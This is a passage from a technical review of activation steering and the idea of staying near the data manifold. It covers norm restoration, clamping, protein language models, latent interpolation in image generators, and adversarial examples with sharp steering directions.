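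Some of their results fit the manifold view better. Coherence collapsed sooner when they steered towards an extreme persona than when they steered away from it, towards neutral answers. Ordinary inputs rarely produce extreme personas, so steering towards one is more likely to move activations outside their natural range.

They also found that common measurements did not detect the collapse. Accuracy on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, moved by no more than half a percentage point for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relationship with coherence. It is therefore risky to infer from benchmark scores that a steering strength is safe, and this also affects how much weight to give the evidence for simpler guards.

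### Restoring the norm and clamping

GLP for the eight-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters of its own, so cheaper guards are attractive. The simplest restores the activation's original length (its norm) after the edit:

h̃ ← h̃ · ‖h‖/‖h̃‖

where h is the original activation and h̃ the edited one. Suppose h is 20 units long and the edit adds 20 units at right angles to it. The sum is 28.3 units long. After rescaling, it is 20 again, with 14.1 units from each part. The activation still points 45° away from where it started, so norm restoration can't undo a change of direction. Its main effect is on the balance with later layers: if the residual stream stays too long, the updates those layers add to it count for less.

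Clamping limits the activation's component along the steering direction v. With v scaled to length 1, it computes s = h̃·v, finds the nearest value ŝ in an allowed range, and adds (ŝ − s)v to the activation. In the example, a ceiling of 10 would reduce the component along v from 14.1 to 10 and leave the part perpendicular to v unchanged.

In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues combined both guards with a repetition penalty, which makes recently used words less likely. When they steered Gemma 2 2B to be less toxic, turning on all three together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and reduced repetition by about two thirds.

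Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the activations near the manifold, but their experiment can't establish that. It tested clamping together with a repetition penalty, which reduces repetition directly without changing the activations, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also write that the gains didn't come from weaker steering, because they applied the same vector in both conditions. However, clamping can weaken that vector, and the comparison doesn't include toxicity scores, so weaker steering could still account for some of the improvement.

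The main proposal is to steer only some of the tokens, chosen at random. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of them kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma, both perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, so steering every token causes some avoidable damage. But partial steering doesn't work equally well for every task. When the goal was to make Gemma's text fearful, steering half of the tokens had less than half the effect of steering 90%.

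### Repaired activations in damaged proteins

Protein language models treat a protein as text written in 20 letters, one for each amino acid. The closest equivalent of coherence is whether the protein would fold into a stable shape, which researchers estimate from the confidence of a structure-prediction program. These models are useful here because researchers have applied both norm restoration and GLP to them.

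Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained a GLP on 500 million activations from a small version of the protein model ESM-2. They steered three properties, including hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water), and restored the norm after every edit. The activations still became unnatural, as measured by GLP's loss, which rose from 0.87 without steering to 1.74 at the highest strength. One pass of the correction reduced the loss to 0.94.

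The correction also made steering more effective. At a moderate strength, proteins steered up and proteins steered down differed in hydrophobicity by about 3.5 standard deviations with the correction, and by only 0.2 without it. Leaving the manifold may therefore weaken an edit, because later layers don't respond to an off-manifold activation as they would to a natural one.

But the finished proteins were no more natural than those from uncorrected steering, and they folded no better, mainly because of the generation procedure. It hides a random tenth of the protein, has the model fill it in, and repeats this 30 times, which replaces about 96% of the amino acids at least once. Even without steering, this reduced the fold confidence of one set of proteins from 0.65 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stronger steering barely lowered it further. The procedure does so much damage that the experiment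 can't show whether unnatural activations also harm the structure.

It does show that natural activations at each step don't guarantee a natural result. The model fills in letters, and in the next round it computes new activations from the letters alone. Similarly, in text, a single odd word can affect everything the model writes after it.

The correction also had a bias. Without steering, ordinary resampling moved proteins towards average hydrophobicity, whether they started low or high. With GLP, hydrophobicity rose in both groups because the correction favoured amino acids such as leucine and valine. Moving an activation back to the manifold moves it towards what is typical under the generative model, which can itself act as steering.

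### Failure by moving inward

In August 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported a failure in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* that the phrase "too far from the manifold" describes badly. They steered a larger ESM-2 model towards solubility and heat stability, again restoring the norm after each edit. As they increased the strength for solubility, predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but fold confidence fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In an extreme case, the model generated a long string of only the amino acid glycine, and the solubility predictor gave it a 99% chance of being soluble.

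The study measured how natural a protein's activations were with a simplified squared Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. For each of the 1,280 coordinates at a middle layer, it squared the distance from the natural mean in standard deviations, then summed the results and averaged this score over the protein. Proteins generated without steering averaged 1,226. Strong steering moved the activations closer to the natural mean, lowering the score to about 640, close to the 604 that random strings of amino acids receive.

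In high dimensions, activations are rarely close to the mean. If 1,280 coordinates are independent and normally distributed, their squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 1,280, give or take 51. Natural activations then form a thin shell around the mean, and an activation at the mean itself is extremely unlikely. It would still pass a rule that only sets a maximum distance, such as the 95th-percentile cutoff that Vogels and colleagues use. Restoring an activation's norm can also leave it too close to the mean. In two dimensions with a mean of (10, 0), the activations (10, 1) and (10.05, 0) have about the same norm, but the first is 1 unit from the mean and the second is only 0.05.

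However, the low score may be an effect of the damage rather than its cause. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by running the finished protein through the model again, and random strings get the same score without any steering. Steering could have produced a poor sequence in some other way, and that sequence would then produce contracted activations.

Leaving the manifold can still be useful for screening even if it is only a symptom of lost coherence. Zhang and colleagues discard any protein that scores below 1,229, which is 1,280 minus one standard deviation of the idealized shell, and set no upper limit. The table shows averages for 128 proteins per condition at a moderate steering strength.

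| Proteins | Predicted solubility | Fold confidence, solubility runs | Predicted melting point | Fold confidence, heat-stability runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.514 | 0.578 | 52.1 °C | 0.578 |
| Unsteered, filtered | 0.611 | 0.723 | 52.1 °C | 0.723 |
| Steered | 0.404 | 0.401 | 56.8 °C | 0.446 |
| Steered, filtered | 0.491 | 0.647 | 63.6 °C | 0.633 |

The filter kept 16% of the proteins steered for solubility and 20% of those steered for heat stability, and those it kept had much higher fold confidence. The proteins it kept after steering for heat stability had higher heat stability and fold confidence than unfiltered, unsteered proteins. Steering for solubility had made the average protein less soluble, and filtering the unsteered proteins gave higher solubility and fold confidence than filtering the steered ones. The filter also removed half of the unsteered proteins, and the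 rest had better average scores, so it partly selects well-structured proteins in general.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 32 combinations of settings to try to prevent the damage during generation. One combination clamped the edit at every layer and raised the predicted melting point from 55.3 °C to 64.1 °C with no loss of fold confidence. This is better evidence for clamping than the joint test on Gemma. No combination did as well for solubility without harming the structure.

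The filter stops working at very high steering strength. When Zhang and colleagues steered for heat stability at four times the strength in the table, the average score rose again to 1,398 and all 128 proteins passed, even though their fold confidence was only 0.47 and their predicted melting point had dropped to 44.5 °C. They describe this as an outward failure, which a filter with no upper limit would miss. But scores of unsteered proteins have a standard deviation of 317, so 1,398 is well within the ordinary range. An upper limit loose enough to keep most natural proteins would also pass most of the steered ones, because their activations are at a normal distance from the mean but presumably in the wrong direction.

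## What interpolation in image generators shows

Anyone can check an image generator's output by looking at it, whereas checking a steered protein requires a structure-prediction program and checking steered text requires a grader or a benchmark. Since at least 2017, researchers have asked whether a straight line between two of a generator's internal codes passes through believable images, so this work is the clearest parallel to the dispute over steering.

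### The length of a path through latent space

An image generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image f(z). In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each training image into a code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, without an encoder, to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The designers of both choose the distribution of codes in advance, usually a normal distribution centred on zero.

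Latent traversal means decoding a series of codes along a path. The simplest path is the straight line (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, which is also the formula for linear steering between two averages. Equal steps along this line don't necessarily change the image by equal amounts. Nine steps might change almost nothing, and the tenth might turn a 0 into a 1.

The pullback metric JᵀJ, where J is now the decoder's table of slopes, measures these changes. The length of a path z(t) is

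L = ∫ √(z′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ z′(t)) dt

which adds up how much the pixels change along the way. The geodesic is the path with the smallest total, and its points are spaced so that each step changes the image by the same amount. It can only pass through images the decoder can produce. Without that restriction, the shortest path between two images would be a crossfade, in which one picture fades out while the other fades in.

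### Walls around the data

A decoder learns only from the codes of training images, so its slopes elsewhere are unreliable. If its output happens to change little across an empty region, that region looks like a shortcut. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, dealt with this by using the decoder's own uncertainty. Their VAE decoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel, and the expected metric is

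M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The second term makes a path longer wherever the uncertainty changes. Suppose an image has one pixel and two codes lie on opposite sides of an empty region. Crossing the region changes the mean by 2, while a detour through the data changes it by a total of 6, so the crossing is shorter if only the mean counts. But if σ rises from 0.1 to 5 in the middle of the region and falls back to 0.1, the crossing has a length of at least 9.8, and the detour is shorter.

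This works only if σ grows with distance from the data, and in standard VAEs it often doesn't. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore computed σ with a different kind of network, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the clusters of training codes. This builds the location of the data into the metric, which is largely why their paths follow the data.

They compared the two kinds of path on a VAE trained on 0s and 1s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The image switched abruptly from one digit to the other along the straight line but changed gradually along the geodesic. A VAE trained on video frames showed the same contrast. The metric also helped to sort digits into groups without labels. The score for agreement with the true digits rose from 78% to 94% for 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

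The clustering result is strong, but the interpolation result is weaker evidence for curved routes. An abrupt change can also occur because the points on a straight line are too far apart, and adding points where the image changes quickly would smooth the sequence too. In steering, this would mean raising α in smaller steps near the value where the behaviour flips. A curved route is necessary only where the straight line passes through bad images, because smaller steps would not avoid them.

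### Faces and house numbers

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, found much less need for curved paths. They first trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface, where the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the straight line's path. They then trained VAEs with 32-number codes on two sets of real images: 202,599 celebrity faces (CelebA) and about 530,000 digits from photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

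On the real images, geodesics were only slightly shorter than straight lines, and the two sequences of images looked much alike. Average faces computed in the two ways also looked much alike, as did edits that turned black hair blond or opened a closed mouth. Shao and colleagues also scored how well each kind of distance grouped similar images, with 1 as the best possible score. On faces, geodesic distance scored 0.778 and straight-line distance scored 0.764. On house numbers, they scored 0.9025 and 0.9021.

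They concluded that the surface of generated images has almost no curvature of the kind that can be measured within the surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper has none of this curvature, because a straight line drawn on the flat sheet is still the shortest route along the paper after rolling. A surface can therefore bend a great deal through image space and still count as flat.

The disagreement with Arvanitidis and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Shao and colleagues measured length using only the decoder's main output, so nothing in their metric forced paths to go around empty regions. Their result shows that the image changes fairly evenly across latent space, but not that every straight line stays among realistic images. They also tested only one kind of VAE and called for checks on others.

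Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, proposed a way to do such checks. They pick a random code, move a fixed distance in the direction that changes the image fastest, and search for a curve between the two points that is shorter than the straight line. For a VAE with two-number codes trained on four MNIST digits, the curve was on average 10.2% shorter over 1,000 trials, though the reduction varied widely across the latent space. When they encoded the same 20 pairs of images with two different VAEs, the reductions for a given pair could also differ greatly, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

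The shortest path also depends on what counts as a change. When Michelis and Becker measured changes in a digit classifier's output instead of in pixels, the best path passed through as few other digits as possible. Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a path between two weekdays to pass through the days in between.

### Training a generator to be flat

Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that geodesics, or shortest paths, can look worse than straight lines. In ProGAN, a pretrained generator of high-resolution faces, the shortest paths were direct but often blurry. They attribute this to crossfading, since the more varied the images a generator can produce, the closer its shortest path comes to fading one face into another.

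Their remedy adds a penalty to the length of each step, and the penalty grows as the discriminator's realism score falls. The new path was much better where the straight line had passed through distorted faces, and more direct where the straight line had given good images by a roundabout route. When the straight line was already direct and realistic, the method left it almost unchanged. The discriminator's scores were not always reliable. One version gave higher scores to brightly lit images, which biased the paths towards white faces.

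Some generators avoid the problem during training. Petzka and colleagues describe how StyleGAN, a later face generator, was trained with a penalty on curvature so that straight lines would be close to shortest paths. Other researchers have done the same for VAEs, and *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the idea to diffusion models. Petzka and colleagues warn that the constraint may reduce image quality.

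The value of curved paths therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as on what it represents. A face generator doesn't need a curved latent space, because its designer can train it to have a straight one. Ordinary language-model training has no term that rewards straight paths in the residual stream, so any straightness there is a by-product, and researchers have to check for it.

### Arcs in noise space

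When a diffusion model removes noise deterministically, each noise vector leads to one image, and running the steps backwards gives the noise vector for an existing image. Researchers can then interpolate between two noise vectors and decode the points in between.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works with 16,384 numbers per image. If each is independent noise with variance 1, the vector's length is about √16,384 = 128, give or take 0.7. The midpoint of a straight line between two such vectors has a length of only about 91, which practically never occurs in pure noise. This is the inward failure that appeared in steered proteins, and in images it shows up as blur and lost detail. Spherical interpolation avoids it by following an arc:

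z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) z₀ + sin(tθ) z₁] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For perpendicular vectors, the midpoint is 0.71z₀ + 0.71z₁, which has a length of 128 again. This needs no fitted manifold or learned metric, because the designers know the distribution of the noise.

The pullback metric doesn't help improve on the arc. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the geodesic between two pictures always decodes to a crossfade, because noise and image have the same number of dimensions and the decoder can therefore produce every image on the straight line between the pictures.

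Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, measured length by probability instead. A step counts for ten times as much where the density is a tenth as high. A diffusion model makes this calculation possible because it estimates the score, the direction in which log-density rises fastest. They started from the arc and adjusted the points in between to shorten the path. They also tested 40 simple synthetic videos in which one thing changed, such as the position of a cube. Many were already close to geodesics, which suggests that the metric captures natural change.

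In Yu and colleagues' interpolation tests, their optimized path did better than the plain arc on two of four measures and worse on the other two. On 100 pairs of animals and human faces, optimizing the path halved the unevenness of the steps (from 0.032 to 0.016) and slightly raised a score for image quality (from 0.584 to 0.607). But the Fréchet distance between generated and original images worsened from 24.7 to 33.9, and the total perceptual change rose from 0.874 to 0.960. The pattern was the same on their two other datasets. Yu and colleagues caution that Fréchet distance is unreliable on such small sets.

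### Running parallel to the manifold

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, argue that a path drawn to high density tends to lose detail, because the most probable images are often too smooth. Their metric is JᵀJ, where J contains the slopes of the score. Off the manifold, the score points back towards it. The score changes quickly with distance from the manifold and slowly along it. In the earlier example of two nearly equal coordinates, with standard deviations of 1.41 along the line and 0.1 across it, the score's slope is the inverse of the variance, which is 0.5 along the line and 100 across it. A step across the line therefore counts as 200 times longer than an equal step along it. As a result, the shortest path runs parallel to the manifold and keeps roughly the density of its endpoints.

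The metric needs some noise to work. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models*, Saito and Matsubara (2025) report poor results on clean images, where the score changes erratically, probably because the model has memorized individual training images.

The table gives Fréchet distances from the later paper, where lower is better. All four methods used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first two datasets come from MorphBench, a collection of image pairs for testing interpolation, and the other two contain 50 pairs each.

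| Path | Animated objects | One object into another | Celebrity faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 84.2 | 118.9 | 95.7 | 119.6 |
| Spherical arc | 62.8 | 49.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 |
| Density geodesic (Yu and colleagues) | 28.7 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 25.8 |
| Score geodesic (Saito and Matsubara) | 27.4 | 36.0 | 32.5 | 21.0 |

On the two sets of faces, switching from the straight line to the arc gives more than 90% of the improvement that the best geodesic gives. On animated objects, it gives only 38%, but part of the remaining gain probably doesn't come from the path. The arc and the score geodesic begin and end at the same noise vectors, so the choice of path can't affect how well the original end images are rebuilt. Yet the score geodesic's method rebuilt them with less than half the error. The most likely explanation is that Saito and Matsubara also tuned the text prompts,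 as Yu and colleagues had done.

Video provides a better test because the interpolated frame can be checked against a real one. Saito and Matsubara took three consecutive frames from each of 103 clips, interpolated between the outer two and compared the result with the middle frame. The score geodesic had the lowest error on all three sets of clips. On indoor and outdoor scenes, its squared error was 0.0028, compared with 0.0059 for the density geodesic, 0.0061 for the arc and 0.0063 for the straight line. The tuned prompts may have helped here too, but the density geodesic also used them, so they don't explain the gap between the two geodesics.

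### Editing by noising and denoising

Image editing is a closer analogy to steering than interpolation is, because steering usually has a starting point and a direction rather than two endpoints. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) takes a user's rough coloured strokes, adds noise to them and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise hides the crude brushwork but leaves the layout, and the model fills in realistic detail. Luo and colleagues' Generative Latent Prior repairs steered activations in the same way.

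Adding more noise makes the output more realistic but less faithful to the painting. With t₀ = 0 the output is the painting itself, and with t₀ = 1 it is a random realistic image. Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings. In one comparison, people judged the result more realistic than a GAN's 95% of the time. A painting far from any real image, with an all-white canvas as the extreme case, needs more noise, so the output keeps less of it. A heavily steered activation should pose the same problem, because repairing it would remove more of the edit.

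Saito and Matsubara tested a correction that is closer still to additive steering. Text-to-image models usually strengthen the influence of a prompt by adding a guidance vector Δs at each denoising step, multiplied by a scale w. High values of w distort the image, much as high values of α distort text. The corrected vector Δŝ solves

(I + λG)Δŝ = Δs

where G is their metric. With λ = 0.1 in the two-coordinate example, this keeps 98% of the push along the line and 0.1% of the push across it. (In practice they approximate the solution with a single step.) They generated 30,000 images at each scale. The correction lowered the Fréchet distance from 11.69 to 11.53 at w = 5, from 14.29 to 13.81 at w = 7.5 and from 17.28 to 16.04 at w = 12.5, with no change in how well the images matched their prompts. The improvement grows from about 1% to 7% as guidance gets stronger. Staying near the manifold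 helped most when the push was hard, as Luo and colleagues also found for text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoEdit*, combine small additive steps with repair. Their method, published in April 2026, works as follows:

1. Perturb the noise behind an image slightly, several times, and generate an image from each version.
2. Find the main directions in which these images differ from the original. They form a local frame, an estimate of the directions that stay on the manifold.
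3. Project the desired edit onto the frame and take a small step.
4. Add a little noise and remove it in five steps, then repeat from step 3, updating the frame from time to time.

On celebrity faces, GeoEdit scored 0.79 for preserving the structure of the original image, compared with 0.71 for LOCO, the best of five other methods. The two tied on perceptual similarity. GeoEdit's Fréchet distance was 31.2, close to the unedited generator's 29.3. After about 8 seconds of setup, GeoEdit took 0.5 seconds per edit, compared with 18.6 for LOCO. However, the structure and similarity scores both compare the edited image with the original, so a method that barely changes the image would also score well.

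The most useful result for steering is that, without the projection, edits towards "an old male" had almost no visible effect, because most of each step pointed off the manifold and the denoising erased that part. At a step size of about 90, roughly ten times the normal setting, five denoising steps could no longer bring the image back. Additive edits can therefore work well if each step is small and the local directions have been estimated first. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with prompts. It finds the directions in which a word's embedding changes the images, then adds a multiple of one direction to that embedding.

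### From decoders to the residual stream

In a VAE, the codes fill the latent space, and a straight line between two of them decodes to a path on the surface of generated images. Wurgaft and colleagues' manifold steering does much the same when it interpolates between positions on a fitted curve. Linear steering instead cuts across the space around that curve, which is more like crossfading between two pictures. Shao and colleagues' finding that the surfaces are flat is therefore weak evidence for linear steering. The weekday circle is also flat in their sense, as every curve is, but the straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes near its centre.

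One can also treat the activation as the code and all later layers as the decoder, which makes Shao and colleagues' result more encouraging for linear steering. But a simple arc works so well in an image generator because its designers choose the distribution of its codes. Linear steering lacks this advantage, since no one chooses the distribution of activations, and restoring an activation's length is a poor substitute for knowing that distribution.

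A latent code also affects only one image, whereas an edited activation affects later layers and all the text the model goes on to write. A path along which the next-token prediction changes smoothly may therefore still produce abrupt changes in the full paragraph. Even the Mountain Car network, which output an image, had to predict only one frame.

In language models too, a curved path is worth the extra effort where curvature is high, and those places can only be found by measurement. The gain from curved paths in image generators ranged from about 35% on a saddle to very little on faces, and it changed with the model and the region of latent space. *Curveball Steering* offers one such measurement for language models, a distortion ratio that compares distances along the manifold with straight-line distances. Any measurement has to cover moves as long as the intended edit, because a path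 that is almost straight from Monday to Tuesday can bend a lot by Thursday.

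## What adversarial perturbations show about leaving the manifold

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker starts from an image x and looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the classifier misclassify x + δ. Steering has the same form, but it edits activations instead of pixels, replacing an activation h with h + αv. Adversarial examples show how a network behaves very close to natural points, whereas interpolation tests long moves between them. Researchers discovered the effect in 2013 and still disagree about how much of it comes from leaving the manifold.

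### Attacks that leave the manifold and attacks that stay on it

By 2018, a popular explanation for adversarial images was that they lie off the manifold of natural images, where the classifier has had no training. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tested this on a dataset built so that its manifold was known exactly. The dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe each transformation, so the 784-pixel images of one letter in one font lie on a six-dimensional surface.

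They attacked 1,000 test images by changing the pixels to increase the classifier's error as much as possible, then looked for the point on the surface nearest to each adversarial image. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the surface at nearly a right angle. They found the same for real handwritten characters, where they estimated the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

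They then attacked the classifier with images that stayed on the manifold. For the synthetic letters, they changed the transformation and redrew the letter. For real images, they changed the latent code of a generative model trained on the image's class and decoded the result. These attacks were harder but still worked. One removed the tail of a handwritten "8", and another removed the collar of a pullover. Such a change counts as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, because if a "5" has become a "6", labeling it a "6" is correct.

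As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalization, because the attacker is searching for a natural input that the classifier gets wrong. The link was less clear for pictures of clothing, where the generative model approximated the manifold less well.

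### Dimples in the decision boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, tried to explain why such small off-manifold changes are enough to change a classifier's output. In their model, natural images lie on a thin sheet in a much larger space. Training corrects the classifier only at points on the sheet, so it doesn't constrain the decision boundary elsewhere. The boundary first moves close to the whole sheet, which they call clinging, and then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

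The dimples can be shallow if the classifier's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, but then a short step in that direction also crosses the decision boundary. Such a step looks like noise because it has little to do with how natural images differ from one another.

Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to approximate the manifold for MNIST digits, small CIFAR-10 photographs and larger ImageNet photographs. Compared with unrestricted attacks, those restricted to directions along the manifold had to move an image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far, while those barred from these directions had to move it only 1% to 3% further. On the smaller images, the changes along the manifold were meaningful. For example, the attack turned a plane into a bird by colouring the plane and shortening its wings.

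### Counting dimensions

A right-angled departure is less surprising than it sounds, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a thin surface. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/n of its squared length in each one. A flat subspace with k dimensions therefore contains k/n of it. For a 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation space, that is

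64 / 4,096 = 1.6%

A random edit 8 units long moves the activation about 1 unit within the subspace and 7.9 units out of it. For the synthetic letters, the surface has 6 dimensions out of 784, or 0.8%, so random noise would also have left it at almost a right angle.

Shamir and colleagues made this comparison for their own attacks. The table gives their averages as shares of squared length. The "expected" column is √(n/k), which is how many times farther an on-manifold attack would have to move than an unconstrained one if the classifier were equally sensitive in every direction.

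| Images | Dimensions of the sheet and of the image | Random direction, share along the sheet | Attack, share along the sheet | Extra distance expected | Extra distance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

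Except on MNIST, the attacks were about as perpendicular as random noise, and the extra distance was close to what we would expect from counting dimensions. A typical off-manifold direction therefore doesn't seem much more dangerous than a typical on-manifold one, but there are far more off-manifold directions, and an attacker can combine their effects.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of attack the same number of directions. On CIFAR-10, one attack could change images only along the 500 directions in which training images vary most, and the other only along the 500 in which they vary least. With the same limit on the size of the change, accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second. The manifold may have only about 20 dimensions, far fewer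 than 500, but the result is still the opposite of what one would expect if the directions in which images vary least were the most harmful.

### Training against one kind of attack

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Xiao and colleagues found that training against ordinary attacks gave little protection against on-manifold ones. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the same network trained in four ways.

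| Training | No attack | Ordinary attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Against ordinary attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Against on-manifold attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Against both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

The two attack columns aren't directly comparable, because the on-manifold attack changes a generative model's latent code and doesn't limit how much the pixels change. Results within a column can still be compared. Each kind of training helped mainly against its own attack, and the network resisted both attacks only when it was trained on both. Xiao and colleagues also showed mathematically, for a simple kind of synthetic data, that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions.

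### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, November 2026) gives evidence against the view, held by some early researchers, that adversarial examples are rare, isolated pockets. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the team found the nearest point on the decision boundary, then the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from each direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in between these directions too. This fits the dimpled-manifold model's claim that the decision boundary clings to the image manifold.

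Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space a classifier assigns to one class. They started from random noise and changed it until the classifier was more than 90% confident that the image showed a given class, such as a cat. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. A region that large comes close to almost every image, including photographs of other things.

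The method probably accounts for part of the 3,060 dimensions. If the classifier becomes confident after only a small change, the final images are still mostly noise and vary almost as widely as the noise did. But this also means that a "cat" region lies close to almost any noise image. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues regard off-manifold adversarial examples as a natural consequence of these huge regions. They add that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it.

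These studies all concern input pixels, but *GeoDetect* (2026) examined the internal vectors of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adversarial images produced vectors with more of their squared length in directions that ordinary images rarely use. This supports the off-manifold account for internal states too, though it doesn't show that movement in those directions causes the errors.

### Random directions and worst-case directions

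*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation, which also accounts for why random and adversarial changes can have such different effects. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap slightly. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, and the network can tolerate the small amount of interference, but an attacker can make many small overlaps add up.

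Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, some positively and some negatively, and an edit changes each of the others by 0.1. Each change moves the feature up or down by 0.005. If the signs of the changes are random, most of these contributions cancel and the total is typically about 0.05. If an attacker matches the signs to the overlaps, the total is 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 would filter out the random edit but let the adversarial one through, even though the individual changes are the same size.

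In toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. Nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a real model, so its causal role there is unproven.

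The explanations are also hard to choose between because they often account for the same facts. In a 2019 experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one network, labelled them with the wrong answers it gave, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network still classified many ordinary images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations contain real but fragile clues to the class. Shamir and colleagues say the altered images shift the sheet so that the new boundary stays close to the old one. Gorton and Lewis say the alterations are interfering combinations of useful features.

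The same distinction matters for steering. Suppose an output depends on only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation space. A random step typically changes the output 1/64 (1/√4,096) as much as an equally long step in that direction. If the direction lies outside the natural subspace, both steps are almost entirely off-manifold, so we can't use distance from the manifold to distinguish the harmless step from the harmful one. An experiment that finds little damage from random noise therefore provides almost no evidence about the worst direction.

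*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that natural activations in a language model's residual stream resist small perturbations, more in some directions than in others. Similarly, for images, Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary is much more curved within adversarial subspaces than within random ones.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) held an activation's length and its score for the target concept fixed, then compared the effects of turning the rest of the activation towards different kinds of direction. Perplexity rose least for random directions and most for the directions in which activations vary most. These high-variance directions probably carry much of the information about the prompt, so disturbing them can worsen predictions even if the activation still looks natural.

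### Sharp directions in steering vectors

In October 2026, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the most sensitive directions around ordinary steering vectors. They chose a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as −log of its probability. The steering Hessian is the table of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector v:

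H = ∇ᵥ² L(v)

It describes how fast the slope of the loss changes as v changes. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one of them. The 15 with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are the "sharp" directions. If P projects a vector onto them, the cleaned vector is

v_clean = v − Pv

Azizi and colleagues tested this on three models of seven to eight billion parameters, using four behaviours and three layers in each, for a total of 36 conditions. The sharp part typically made up 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. At 5%, removing it shortens the vector by about 2.5%, and the cosine similarity between the original and cleaned vectors is about 0.975. Fifteen random directions would contain about 0.4% of the squared length, so steering vectors overlap with the sharp directions more than chance would predict.

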